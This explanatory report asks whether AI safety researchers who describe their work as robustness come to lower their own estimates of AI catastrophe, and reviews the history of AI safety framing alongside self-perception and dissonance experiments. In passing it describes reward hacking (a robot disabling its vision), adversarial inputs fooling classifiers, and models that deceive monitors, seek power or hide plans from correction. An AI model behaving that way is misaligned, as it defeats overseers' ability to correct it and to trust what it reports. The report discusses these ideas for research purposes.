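# Does using mainstream vocabulary change what AI researchers privately believe about risk?

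## How research on AI catastrophe came to be described as robustness, and what is being asked

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a disaster of comparable scale. Researchers who take it seriously mostly worry about systems more capable than people that pursue goals their designers did not intend and that nobody can correct or switch off. "Existential risk" is a near-synonym that also covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in the rationalist community, an online circle interested in reasoning and AI, and spread in 2023 after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. It has since appeared in the titles of academic papers such as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*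 (2025). People count different outcomes as doom, so their estimates are not always comparable.

Much of the research that bears on this risk is described in milder terms, such as robustness. In machine learning, robustness means that a system keeps performing well when its inputs are unusual or hostile, and researchers can want that without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe an experiment with hostile inputs in which researchers built a toy turtle that a standard image classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. In another experiment, changing a single pixel fooled a classifier on about 68% of images. Dario Amodei, who had recently joined OpenAI, gave an everyday example of unusual input in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He said that a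 speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms does terribly on accented or noisy speech.

A researcher who fears extinction can therefore accurately describe a project to colleagues as robustness work. The question here is whether doing so for years lowers that researcher's own p(doom) or changes only the words they use. No published study appears to have tested this directly on AI researchers.

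### From superintelligence to accidents

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates the start of formal work on AI existential safety to the 2000s, when writers moved from futurism towards decision theory and Bayesian reasoning. The best-known warnings came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both worked outside machine learning, and many machine learning researchers were unimpressed. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), a blog post, quotes a press report in which Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

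Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, offered these colleagues something else to work on. Their word for the danger was "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI systems. They illustrated five kinds with an office cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because going round would take longer (negative side effects).
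- It disables its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask the owner about every stray object, and has to guess what to throw away (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop and an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It carries habits learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (robustness to distributional shift, meaning that conditions in use differ from those in training).

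*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions superintelligent agents but sets them aside. It argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the paper on Google's research blog, described its five problems as minor issues today that would matter for future systems.

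Amodei was fairly open about how the two vocabularies related. In the interview Conn published, he told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that he had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system that exist. He added that if an AI more powerful than humans had the paper's problems, it would produce some of the scenarios Bostrom describes. He also reported that Etzioni had praised the paper in the press: "These are the right people asking the right questions." Etzioni made his "fringe" remark later, so he seems to have liked the problems without accepting the catastrophe that some people attached to them. Such a response gives researchers a strong incentive to describe their work without mentioning catastrophe.

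In 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. Among the reasons they gave were that science fiction had popularised the idea first, which put academics off, and that most work relevant to existential safety is also relevant to smaller problems, so authors explain it through those problems to be concrete. They did not object to that overlap, which they thought could lead to useful collaborations, but they listed poor communication about existential risk as a hazard in itself. They cited an argument that climate scientists may underreport their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and asked for attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly. They also noted that when discussion suffers, individuals lose chances to improve their judgement by talking to others. This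 is close to the question here, but the harm they describe comes from conversations that never happen, while the hypothesis in this report is about how speakers' own words affect them.

### The same problems for two audiences

The best-documented case of reframing is the roadmap *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It divides the field into robustness, monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and external safety (the setting in which people use the systems). It discusses "long-term and long-tail risks" and Black Swans, meaning rare events with extreme effects. Its examples are stop signs that confuse self-driving cars, the 2010 stock market Flash Crash and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

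The appendix is more explicit, rating each problem's importance with one to three dots. Three dots mean that progress directly reduces risks from "more plausible permanent catastrophes". Anomaly detection, value learning and the search for hidden functions in models each got three dots, while the two robustness problems each got two.

In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worry about existential risk, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the paper's tone was different because it was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. They then went through many of the same problems again, this time including the risk of catastrophe.

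| Problem | Why it matters, in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues | Why it matters, in the forum post by Hendrycks and co-author |
|---|---|---|
| Honest models | Human monitors get a truer impression of what a model believes | A model could hide its plans until humans can no longer correct its course |
| Power-seeking | It is an unintended goal that sometimes emerges and that researchers could try to detect | Misaligned systems could permanently disempower humanity |
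| Clarifying values | Systems may otherwise optimise the wrong objective when goals ought to change | Humanity may lock in deficient values, or destroy what is of value |

The 2021 paper also warns that advanced systems might learn to deceive the people who monitor them. But it mostly leaves out the last step of the argument, which is how a system that deceives or seeks power could lead to a disaster from which the world does not recover.

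Hendrycks had reasons for the milder vocabulary beyond sparing academics' feelings. In the Alignment Newsletter, he argued that safety needs a rapid accumulation of small improvements, which a few "card-carrying x-risk researchers" could not supply, and that the community would not grow if it sneered at people whose work helps with both near-term and long-term safety. The 2021 roadmap alone was a poor guide to his p(doom). Nine months later, he and Mazeika put existential risk in the title of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) and wrote in the abstract of systems "more powerful than us".

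By 2025 some researchers were making the opposite complaint. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) objects that recent discussion ties AI safety too closely to existential risk, which may shut out people who are committed to safety for other reasons. It reviews peer-reviewed safety papers published up to November 2023. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the same researchers' summary in Tech Policy Press, reports that only a very small fraction of those papers dealt explicitly with extinction. If the engineering vocabulary describes what most of the field works on, as they believe, a researcher who writes about robustness may have no concern about catastrophe to translate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) instead traces the field to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and existential risk, and says the 2016 paper "operationalized" their concerns. In that history, the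 concern about catastrophe was there from the start and was later given a different name.

Extinction had meanwhile become a respectable subject of argument. Brookings, a mainstream Washington think tank, published *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit for which Conn published the Amodei interview in 2016, has since promoted a statement against unsafe superintelligence whose supporters, it says, include AI researchers, faith leaders, policymakers and national security staff. So the pressure to choose mild words has varied. A sentence that might have embarrassed its author at a machine-learning conference in 2016 would probably draw no comment at a policy event in 2026, though it might still irritate a reviewer at a technical workshop. Anyone measuring the effect of vocabulary has to account for when the words were written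 and for which audience.

### Translating, omitting and replacing

"Reframing" covers at least three different acts. Take an invented researcher who believes the following:

> There is a 10% chance that a future AI system with a badly specified goal will pass its tests, pursue that goal after release, and cause human extinction.

She can translate the claim: "There is a 10% chance that a future model with a misspecified objective will pass evaluation, then fail under distributional shift, with permanent loss of the entire human population." The wording is ugly, but it describes the same event with the same probability, so nobody could consistently accept one version and reject the other.

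She can state only part of it: "A future model with a misspecified objective may pass evaluation and then fail under distributional shift." She believes this too, but it leaves out extinction and the 10%. Every extinction of the kind she fears would involve such a failure, so a listener can infer only that extinction by this route is no more likely than the failure. Two colleagues with p(doom)s of 0.1% and 90% could both agree with the sentence.

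Or she can replace the claim with a weaker one: "A future model with a misspecified objective may fail under distributional shift, and the worst result would be an expensive outage." She would then be saying something she does not believe, because she gives extinction a 10% chance and this sentence rules it out.

The published documents mostly omit catastrophic scenarios. The dots in the appendix to the 2021 roadmap come closest to translation, since "permanent catastrophes" keeps the scale of the harm even though it drops the word "extinction". Amodei and colleagues argued that discussing accidents is more productive without the extreme scenarios, which is advice about method and leaves open how large the danger is. None of these papers clearly replaces catastrophe with a lesser concern. Replacement would also be hard to prove from a text, because it depends on whether an author who writes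 about outages, for example, had previously expected a catastrophe.

A word can translate a concern for the speaker while omitting it for the listener. To our researcher, "robustness" may be private shorthand for humanity surviving its most capable machines, while her audience thinks of stop signs. Her own reading is the one that matters to whether her belief changes, but that reading may shift. If, after enough talks, she also thinks of stop signs when she says the word, her translation has become an omission even though her wording is the same. Critch and Krueger warn that safety methods that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. A vocabulary built around present systems might encourage the same mistake.

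The distinction matters because the psychological mechanisms depend on different conditions. A speaker has an obvious reason to feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, when she replaces her claim with a different one, and almost none when she translates it into other vocabulary. Self-perception, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, might occur when she omits a claim, if she treats what she keeps leaving out as evidence of what she thinks.

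### The causal claim and its rivals

Private belief here means what a person thinks is true when they have no audience to please, chiefly the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Stated belief is what they say or write to a particular audience. Even an anonymous survey answer is a stated belief, though its audience has less to offer or withhold.

The hypothesis is about private belief, and it is causal: repeatedly presenting one's work in mainstream vocabulary lowers one's private probability of catastrophe, with the evidence one has seen held constant. Write p(v, e) for the probability that a given researcher would hold after seeing evidence e and using mainstream vocabulary to degree v. The hypothesis is then that

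p(high v, e) < p(low v, e)

for the same person and the same e. Only one side of this comparison ever happens to any real researcher.

Holding e constant excludes indirect effects of word choice, even ones that may be important. A researcher who calls her work robustness gets invited to robustness workshops, meets robustness researchers and reads their papers. If those papers persuade her that the danger is smaller than she thought, her choice of words contributed to the change by changing her evidence. The question here is whether describing her work as robustness changes her belief by itself.

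Milder talk about AI risk has four other possible explanations:

- Strategic presentation: researchers choose words for their effect on an audience, and their private belief stays where it was.
- Learning from evidence: researchers see results that lower their estimate of the danger, and their language follows.
- Selection effects: the average belief in the field changes because people join or leave, with nobody changing their mind.
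- Reverse causation: people who worry less to begin with choose milder words.

In their forum post, Hendrycks and his co-author come close to saying that they present their work strategically. There is also some reason to suspect selection. According to Tech Policy Press, the number of safety papers published each year has risen steadily since 2016, and many of the newcomers may never have had a high p(doom) in the first place.

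Amodei's position in 2016 is harder to classify. He told Baum, in the interview that Conn published, that his interest in safety grew out of brittle speech recognisers and an offensive photo classifier, and that he had always thought researchers should stick to present systems. This looks like reverse causation, since the milder focus came before the milder paper. Yet he also said that extreme scenarios might arrive eventually and that his difference with the people who studied them was "more tactical", which sounds more like strategy. He gave no probability in that interview, and testing the hypothesis requires two from the same person, one from before the years of talking about accidents and one from after.

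## Self-perception: inferring a belief from one's own words

A researcher asked for her p(doom) may base the number on arguments she remembers, an earlier estimate or a feeling of dread. The social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory (published in 1967 and restated in 1972) that people also infer what they believe from their own behavior. A researcher who has spent five years giving talks about robustness might then conclude, with no new evidence about AI, that she can't be very worried about extinction.

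Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, quotes Bem's postulates. People come to know their internal states partly by inferring them from their own behaviour and its circumstances. To the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", they are "functionally in the same position as an outside observer". The inference goes roughly like this:

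1. Someone asks a person what she thinks, or she asks herself.
2. She consults her internal cues, such as feelings and remembered reasons. If they are clear, she answers from them.
3. If they are unclear, she considers what she has said and done.
4. She asks whether the circumstances would have made almost anyone behave that way. If so, she learns little from her behaviour and discounts it.
5. If not, she concludes that she holds the attitude that normally goes with such behaviour.

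Suppose a man has never considered whether he likes rye bread. When a guest asks, he remembers that he buys it every week and answers yes. He infers his preference from his behaviour, as a neighbour would. If his corner shop sold no other bread, he would have to say that he wasn't sure. He feels no discomfort at any point, which is the main difference from cognitive dissonance.

### Bem's simulations

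Bem supported the theory by re-staging dissonance experiments with observers. In the most famous of those experiments, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a tedious task was interesting. Those who received $1 later rated the task more favourably, which dissonance theorists attributed to discomfort at having lied for so little. Bem described a participant to observers, including what he had said and how much he was paid, and asked them to estimate his attitude to the task. Observers who were told he got $1 guessed that he liked the task more than those who were told he got $20. The observers had not lied themselves, so the pattern can arise without anyone feeling uncomfortable.

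But matching answers do not show that the participants reached theirs in the same way. Someone can correctly guess that a friend will order soup without the friend having to guess too. The participants also had more information, since they had sat through the task and could remember being bored.

The observers' answers also depend on how the experimenter sets up the simulation. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) argued that they depend mainly on what observers attend to. Those who focus on the person explain the behaviour by his own motivation, while those who focus on the situation explain it by outside inducements. An experimenter could therefore lead observers to infer different attitudes from the same story. Greenwald points out that Bem considered a failed match uninformative about the theory, since the observers might have received the wrong cues. Simulations are a poor test of the theory if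 a match supports it but a mismatch doesn't count against it.

A recent computer experiment illustrates the problem. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Google's language model Gemma 3 to simulate participants in classic attitude experiments. They programmed some to follow Bem's theory by answering a short series of questions about their own behaviour. Others followed dissonance theory by listing attitudes and beliefs and looking for conflicts between them. A third group followed a variant of dissonance theory in which only threats to a person's sense of being moral or competent matter. In the boring-task experiment, all three groups changed their attitudes as the human participants had, while simulated participants without any of these programs did not.

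So at least three different processes can produce the same answers. Only one experiment let the researchers separate Bem's theory from the others. In it, simulated participants expected to have to eat a worm. They had not yet done anything from which to infer an attitude, and those running on Bem's theory showed no change. Even this result is evidence about the programs more than about people, because Matyas and colleagues tuned the simulations by hand until they behaved stably. In early versions, every participant waited in the same café before the laboratory appointment, which conflicted with some of their invented personalities and caused unintended dissonance.

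### Positions a person accepts and positions a person rejects

By 1975 Greenwald hoped to discourage further experiments meant to decide between self-perception and dissonance. He argued that each theory could explain almost any change of opinion once its supporters reinterpreted the procedure. But he allowed that dissonance theory might be testable through the physiological effects of dissonance, since dissonance is supposed to involve an unpleasant state of arousal and self-perception does not.

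Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, made use of arousal, though they still measured attitudes. They proposed that self-perception theory and dissonance theory were each right in their own domain, depending on how a person regards the position she endorses. Her latitude of acceptance is the range of positions she finds acceptable, including some that are not her favourite, and her latitude of rejection is the range she finds unacceptable. A voter whose ideal top tax rate is 40% might accept anything from 35% to 50% and reject 70%. In their account, self-perception explains why people move towards positions they already found acceptable, and dissonance explains why they move towards positions they had rejected.

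In the experiment, participants committed to endorsing a position from one latitude or the other. Some had little choice. Of those who had a choice, some could also blame any tension they felt on an external stimulus. If dissonance causes attitude change, this excuse should prevent the change, because people who think their tension comes from their surroundings have no reason to relieve it by changing their minds. The excuse should make no difference if self-perception causes the change.

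The results matched the proposal's prediction. Among people who could blame the stimulus, those who endorsed a position in their latitude of acceptance changed their attitudes relative to the low-choice group, while those who endorsed one in their latitude of rejection did not. Discomfort therefore seems a poor explanation of change towards acceptable positions.

Ronis and Greenwald questioned the division, and Fazio, Zanna and Cooper replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory alone could explain the existing data. A single experiment is little support for a general boundary between two kinds of attitude change, but it is the most direct guide to which mechanism might apply to a researcher who uses mainstream vocabulary.

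The hypothetical researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance accepts the sentence "this is robustness work" because it is true. Self-perception theory therefore applies to that sentence, and to anything else she says that she believes and that merely leaves extinction out. Dissonance theory applies only if she replaces her claim with one she rejects. Since the published documents mostly omit catastrophe and rarely deny it, self-perception fits them better than dissonance does.

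The fit is imperfect, though. A participant who endorses a position on an issue and then reports an attitude to the same issue has only a short inference to make, whereas "This is robustness work" takes no position on the probability of extinction. Before it could affect our researcher's p(doom), she would have to infer a position from it, as a stranger in the audience might. Suppose she thinks anything from 3% to 25% is defensible. If she infers that people who give talks like hers typically believe something like 4%, she could move from 10% to 4% without feeling that she had given anything up. If she infers 0.1%, she is more likely to notice that her talks misrepresent her. This would limit the drift to numbers she already finds reasonable, though that range can be wide for a question as uncertain as p(doom).

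### "Cached Selves"

People who worry about AI have long known about this idea. Salamon and Rayhawk (2009) applied it to their own circle in *Cached Selves*, a post on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. A computer caches a result by storing it for reuse instead of calculating it again, and they claimed that people do the same with what they have said. When someone says something without obvious outside pressure, they argued, she stores it as part of her self-image and is then liable to believe it later, even if she was lying when she said it.

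They gave several everyday examples, such as a person who praises friends' poetry slightly too warmly and ends up thinking too highly of the friends. The example closest to the present question is about working for a cause and saying things to engage newcomers, befriend potential donors or win collaborators. They wrote that in this situation "my beliefs are liable to move toward whatever my allies want to hear." A safety researcher does much the same when she describes her work so that machine-learning colleagues will join in.

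The effect could also raise a researcher's p(doom). Salamon and Rayhawk suggest that someone who has been spending time with "singularitarians", people who expected superhuman AI to transform the world, should somewhat distrust her singularitarian impressions. By the same reasoning, a researcher who talks about extinction every week to colleagues who already fear it could come to overestimate the danger. Many safety researchers talk both to such colleagues and to mainstream audiences. If Hendrycks inferred his beliefs from his words, he could have used those in the 2021 roadmap or the different ones in the forum post.

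Part of the post's evidence is the foot-in-the-door effect, the finding that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In Salamon and Rayhawk's retelling, Freedman and Fraser sent a supposed volunteer to ask homeowners to put a big, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their yards.

| What happened two weeks before the request for the big sign | Homeowners who agreed to the big sign |
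|---|---|
| No earlier request | 19% |
| A different volunteer asked them to display a three-inch "Drive safely" sign | 76% |
| A volunteer for another organisation asked them to sign a petition to "keep America beautiful" | Nearly half |

Nearly everyone had agreed to the small requests, so the difference can't be due mainly to uncooperative people dropping out. The petition result is more surprising because the petition had nothing to do with driving. Salamon and Rayhawk suggest that the homeowners in the three-inch-sign group had come to see themselves as people who cared about safe driving.

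They also describe an experiment in which Freedman told boys aged seven to nine not to play with an attractive toy robot. Some boys heard severe threats or had an adult watching them, and others heard only mild threats and had nobody watching. When a different adult later said they could play with the robot, most of the first group did, while most of the second group still left it alone. This fits Bem's discounting step, because a boy who remembers a severe threat can use it to explain why he obeyed, while a boy who remembers a mild one may conclude that he did not much want the robot.

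Neither experiment resembles a researcher estimating a probability. The yard-sign experiment measured whether homeowners agreed to a sign, and the self-image that supposedly led them to agree is an interpretation. The homeowners also had little reason to think hard about lawn signs, whereas a safety researcher may think about extinction every working day. The two findings make it plausible that small, freely chosen acts can affect later behaviour, but applying them to p(doom) is a large extrapolation.

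In a 2021 update, one of the post's authors was more cautious still, writing that a large majority of priming studies probably failed to replicate, though the author had not looked into this in depth. Priming is the supposed effect of incidental cues on later judgement, which the post had treated as related to its own subject. The author still used many of the post's strategies and found them subjectively useful, but warned readers not to believe in them on the basis of the studies cited. Researchers have since returned to cognitive dissonance, the source of the post's opening example, most notably in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024).

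The strategies themselves, which Salamon and Rayhawk put forward for consideration without recommending them, are useful here because they target different steps of Bem's inference:

- Tenure, independent wealth and anonymity reduce the pressure to say things one doesn't believe.
- "Treat $1 like a gun" means regarding anything said under a slight incentive as if someone had forced it, and so discounting it.
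- Working from the raw data, with distrust of one's earlier conclusions, gives a person something other than her past statements to reason from.
- Taking care to say only what the evidence best supports prevents false statements from entering the self-image at all.

The last of these would do little for our researcher. Her sentence about robustness is well supported by evidence, and she can be honest in every talk without mentioning extinction. If her silence affects her belief, she would also need to discount that silence as evidence of what she believes.

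### Do Bem's two conditions hold for AI researchers?

Self-perception should matter most when internal cues are weak and outside pressure does not explain the behaviour. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact, though Bem's theory does not require people to calculate anything.

Suppose our researcher can't quite remember whether her p(doom) is 10% or 2%, and she notices that she gave a talk without mentioning extinction. Suppose also that in a relaxed setting, 30% of researchers whose p(doom) is 10% would leave it out, compared with 90% of those whose p(doom) is 2%. The omission is three times as likely from the less worried group. At a workshop where people disapprove of the subject, the figures are 95% and 99%, so hardly anybody mentions extinction, whatever they believe. Applying Bayes' rule and averaging over the two possibilities gives the following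 estimates.

| How sure she was that her p(doom) is 10% | Estimate before the talk | Estimate after a talk in a relaxed setting | Estimate after a talk at the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 9.6% |

Her estimate falls by a third when she is unsure of her belief and nothing obliged her to be silent. In the other cases it falls slightly or not at all. If she speaks under pressure at the workshop but later remembers it as relaxed, her estimate will fall too far, to 4.0% instead of the 5.9% her behaviour justified.

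The condition about internal cues looks fairly easy to meet. Nobody can feel the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction the way they can feel whether a task is boring, and there are no past cases to check an estimate against. A researcher may well give a slightly different number each time someone asks.

Still, her talks are only part of her behaviour. She may have left a better-paid job to work on safety, or she may spend her evenings arguing about extinction with friends. A stranger who knew this would not think she was unconcerned, even if she often said "robustness". Self-perception would then support her worry. The people most exposed to a change in belief are those whose other behaviour doesn't show concern, such as a researcher who would have worked on robustness anyway and has no worried friends.

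A written forecast would give her a clearer cue than memory does, but experiments have had mixed results on whether reminding people of an earlier opinion keeps it from changing. Greenwald discusses two experiments in which students wrote essays against student control of the university curriculum. Snyder and Ebbesen asked some students to think about their own views before writing, and the results mostly fitted the prediction that this would reduce attitude change. Ross and Shulman reminded some students, after the essay, of opinions they had stated a week earlier, and those students changed their attitudes more than students who weren't reminded.

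Greenwald suspected that the different timings and procedures explained the conflict. He also showed how a reminder of an earlier view could strengthen a self-perception effect. In his example, a priest long known for opposing abortion legislation appears at a demonstration with a pro-abortion sign. Onlookers may think his views are stronger than the other demonstrators' because he appears to be a convert. Similarly, a researcher who finds her old forecast of 20% after years of talks about stop signs could decide that she must have changed her mind. The students, however, were arguing against their own opinions, which a researcher who calls her work robustness is not doing. Her old forecast probably gives her some protection if she rereads it before each talk, but very little if she doesn't look at it.

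The condition about outside pressure is harder to satisfy, at least for people who chose their words deliberately. Anyone with a reason as clear as the one Hendrycks and his co-author gave in their forum post can explain the omission without concluding anything about p(doom). A student who picked up the vocabulary from a supervisor may not remember any reason. But if she sees that everyone in her field talks this way, she can attribute her words to convention and likewise infer nothing about her own beliefs.

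That leaves researchers who could easily mention extinction but don't. Tenure, which *Cached Selves* suggests as a defence, may put people in this position. A tenured professor can speak openly, so if she keeps her old vocabulary out of habit, she can no longer attribute it to career pressure. Self-perception therefore predicts more drift in belief where people can easily speak frankly, such as at a policy event in 2026, than at a machine-learning conference in 2016. Finding lower p(doom)s among people who still use mild words at such policy events would not confirm this, because those who worry least have the least reason to change their vocabulary.

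## Cognitive dissonance: saying what one does not believe

Suppose a colleague at a conference lunch asks our researcher whether she believes "all that extinction stuff", and she laughs and says no. She knows she gives extinction a 10% chance, so she doesn't need to infer her opinion from her behaviour. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance concerns what happens to a belief after the person who holds it says the opposite.

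Festinger used "cognition" for any piece of knowledge or opinion, including knowledge of what one has done. By the usual definition, which Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues give in *Cognitive Dissonance*, two relevant cognitions are inconsistent when the opposite of one follows from the other. Their example is Paul, who speaks passionately against animal cruelty while eating a steak. People find such inconsistency uncomfortable and try to relieve the discomfort, for instance by changing one of the cognitions.

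Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, applied this to a person who believes X and has publicly said "not X":

1. His belief clashes with his knowledge of what he said, because people who believe X would normally say X.
2. Anything that induced him to say "not X", such as a reward or a threat, fits with his having said it.
3. Let D be the sum of the cognitions that clash and C the sum of those that fit, with important ones counting for more. His total dissonance then depends on D/(D + C).
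4. He can reduce it by moving his opinion towards what he said.

This is why they expected a small payment to change opinions more than a large one. With invented numbers, suppose the lie contributes D = 4. If a small payment contributes C = 1, the ratio is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If a large payment contributes C = 16, the ratio is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2. A large payment gives the person a good explanation for lying, which leaves little to reconcile. If the payment is too small, the person won't lie, so opinion should change most when the payment is only just enough. Reinforcement theory, which was influential at the time, suggested instead that a bigger reward should have a bigger effect.

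Kelman found in 1953 that a large reward changed opinions less than a smaller one. But more of his participants complied when the reward was larger, so the people he compared may have differed to begin with.

### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour putting 12 spools on a tray and taking them off again, then another half hour giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then explained, falsely, that the study compared people who had no expectations of the tasks with people who had heard from a hired student that the tasks were fun. He told some participants that the hired student had cancelled, and offered them $1 to take the student's place now and be on call in future. He made the same request of others but offered $20, more than $200 in today's money. A control group received no request.

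Those who agreed had two minutes to tell the next "participant", a young woman working for the experimenters, how enjoyable the tasks were. She said a friend had called them boring, and most of the men assured her that they were very interesting. An interviewer who did not know which group each man was in then asked for his honest opinion, supposedly for the psychology department's review of its experiments. The average ratings, on scales from −5 to +5, were as follows.

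| Group (20 men in each) | How enjoyable the tasks were | Desire to take part in a similar experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The $1 group's enjoyment ratings differed significantly from those of both other groups. The differences on the second question were about as large but more variable, and did not reach the usual threshold for significance. The men paid $20 told the same lie as those paid $1 but rated the tasks much as the control group did.

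The groups were small, and Festinger and Carlsmith discarded another 11 men, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some had become suspicious, some had refused the job, and two had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. People who refuse to lie, or who lie badly, may also be hard to persuade that a dull task was enjoyable. Removing more of them from the $1 group could have raised its average a little.

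### From payment to choice

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They typically asked students to write an essay in favour of a policy they opposed, telling some that they were free to refuse and simply instructing others to write. Like the $20, the instruction was meant to give students a way to explain their behaviour without changing their minds. According to Buttlar and colleagues, researchers came to regard free choice as necessary for this kind of attitude change.

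The evidence was extensive but came from very small experiments. In 1983 Croyle and Cooper had 30 students, ten in each of three groups, write about banning alcohol on campus. Vaidis and Sleegers calculated an effect size (d) of 2.40 from the paper's statistics, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues collected about a hundred such experiments in *When Replication Fails* (2024) and found a median of 13.5 participants per condition. An experiment needs 86 per condition to detect a typical effect in social psychology (d = 0.43) four times out of five. The largest of the earlier experiments had 70, and none was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not publicly committed to a design and analysis in advance.

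### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and Sleegers led a preregistered replication based on Croyle and Cooper's experiment, in which 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. Most of the students had rated, at least a week beforehand, how far they agreed that their university should raise tuition fees. On a scale from 1 to 9 they averaged about 1.6, close to the strongest possible disagreement. (Two laboratories used other unpopular policies, harder exams and classes at 6 a.m.)

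In the laboratory, students read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase in fees. Each session then followed one of three procedures:

- Free choice: the experimenter reminded students that the next task was completely voluntary, asked whether they were willing to do it and had them sign a form. They then wrote arguments in favour of the increase.
- Imposed: the experimenter told students to begin, and they wrote the same kind of essay.
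- Neutral: students received the same reminder and form as the free-choice group, but wrote about other policies that future committees should look into.

The students had at most five minutes and believed that their arguments would go directly to the committee. Vaidis and Sleegers excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose, would not be at the same university the following year, or had their sessions disturbed. They also dropped one laboratory because too many of its participants had refused to write the essay. That left 3,822 students for comparing attitudes after the essay and 2,724 for measuring change from the earlier rating.

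| Condition | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Change in support for the policy (points on the 9-point scale) | Felt uncomfortable (1 to 5) | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 6.50 | +1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Imposed | 4.44 | +0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Neutral | 6.91 | +0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

Giving students a choice about writing the essay made no detectable difference to their attitudes. The effect size was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11), whereas two meta-analyses of earlier experiments had found 0.51 and 0.81. Writing in favour of the policy did change attitudes. The freely chosen essay had an effect size of 0.31 compared with the neutral essay, so its average writer shifted more than about 62% of the neutral group. Both results held when Vaidis and Sleegers excluded students who had refused to write or had argued for the wrong side.

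Support for the proposed increase rose by 1.00 among students who wrote essays defending it, but it also rose by 0.47 among students who wrote about something else, so the essay itself accounts for about half a point. Someone who starts at 1.6 on a scale that begins at 1 has little room to move down, and hearing that a committee was considering the policy may have made it seem less outrageous. The students who defended the policy still averaged only 2.6 afterwards, so they remained firmly against it.

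### Why the result troubles the theory

Students who had to write the essay changed their views as much as students who were free to refuse. Dissonance and self-perception theory, in their usual forms, both predict that the students who had to write it would change less. Under dissonance theory, the requirement gave them an excuse, which should have added to C and reduced their dissonance. Under self-perception theory, a student who was told to argue for higher fees can attribute her essay to the instruction and learn nothing about her own view from it.

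The study still found an effect of writing. In *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, the Association for Psychological Science's news summary of the study, Sleegers said this effect tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. Festinger's original version was about inconsistency, and later researchers made choice central. A supporter of the theory could drop the requirement of choice and keep the rest.

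The evidence that discomfort drives the change in attitude is less favourable. Both groups who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and conflict than the neutral group. If these feelings drove the change, adjusting for them statistically should shrink the gap in attitude between the free-choice and neutral groups. Instead, the gap grew from 0.46 points to 0.51 after adjusting for discomfort and 0.63 after adjusting for conflict. Within the free-choice group, the students who felt worse while writing were less favourable to the policy afterwards.

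Vaidis and Sleegers therefore found no evidence that discomfort had motivated the change. They were cautious about this finding because they had not designed the study to examine feelings and had asked about them only after measuring attitudes. A student who had already changed her mind might remember the writing as less unpleasant than it was.

They also argued that the discomfort contradicts a self-perception explanation, which involves no unpleasant feelings. That seems too strong, because if the discomfort did not cause the change, it is little evidence of what did. Students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, which requires neither discomfort nor a lack of excuses.

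### Criticism of the replication

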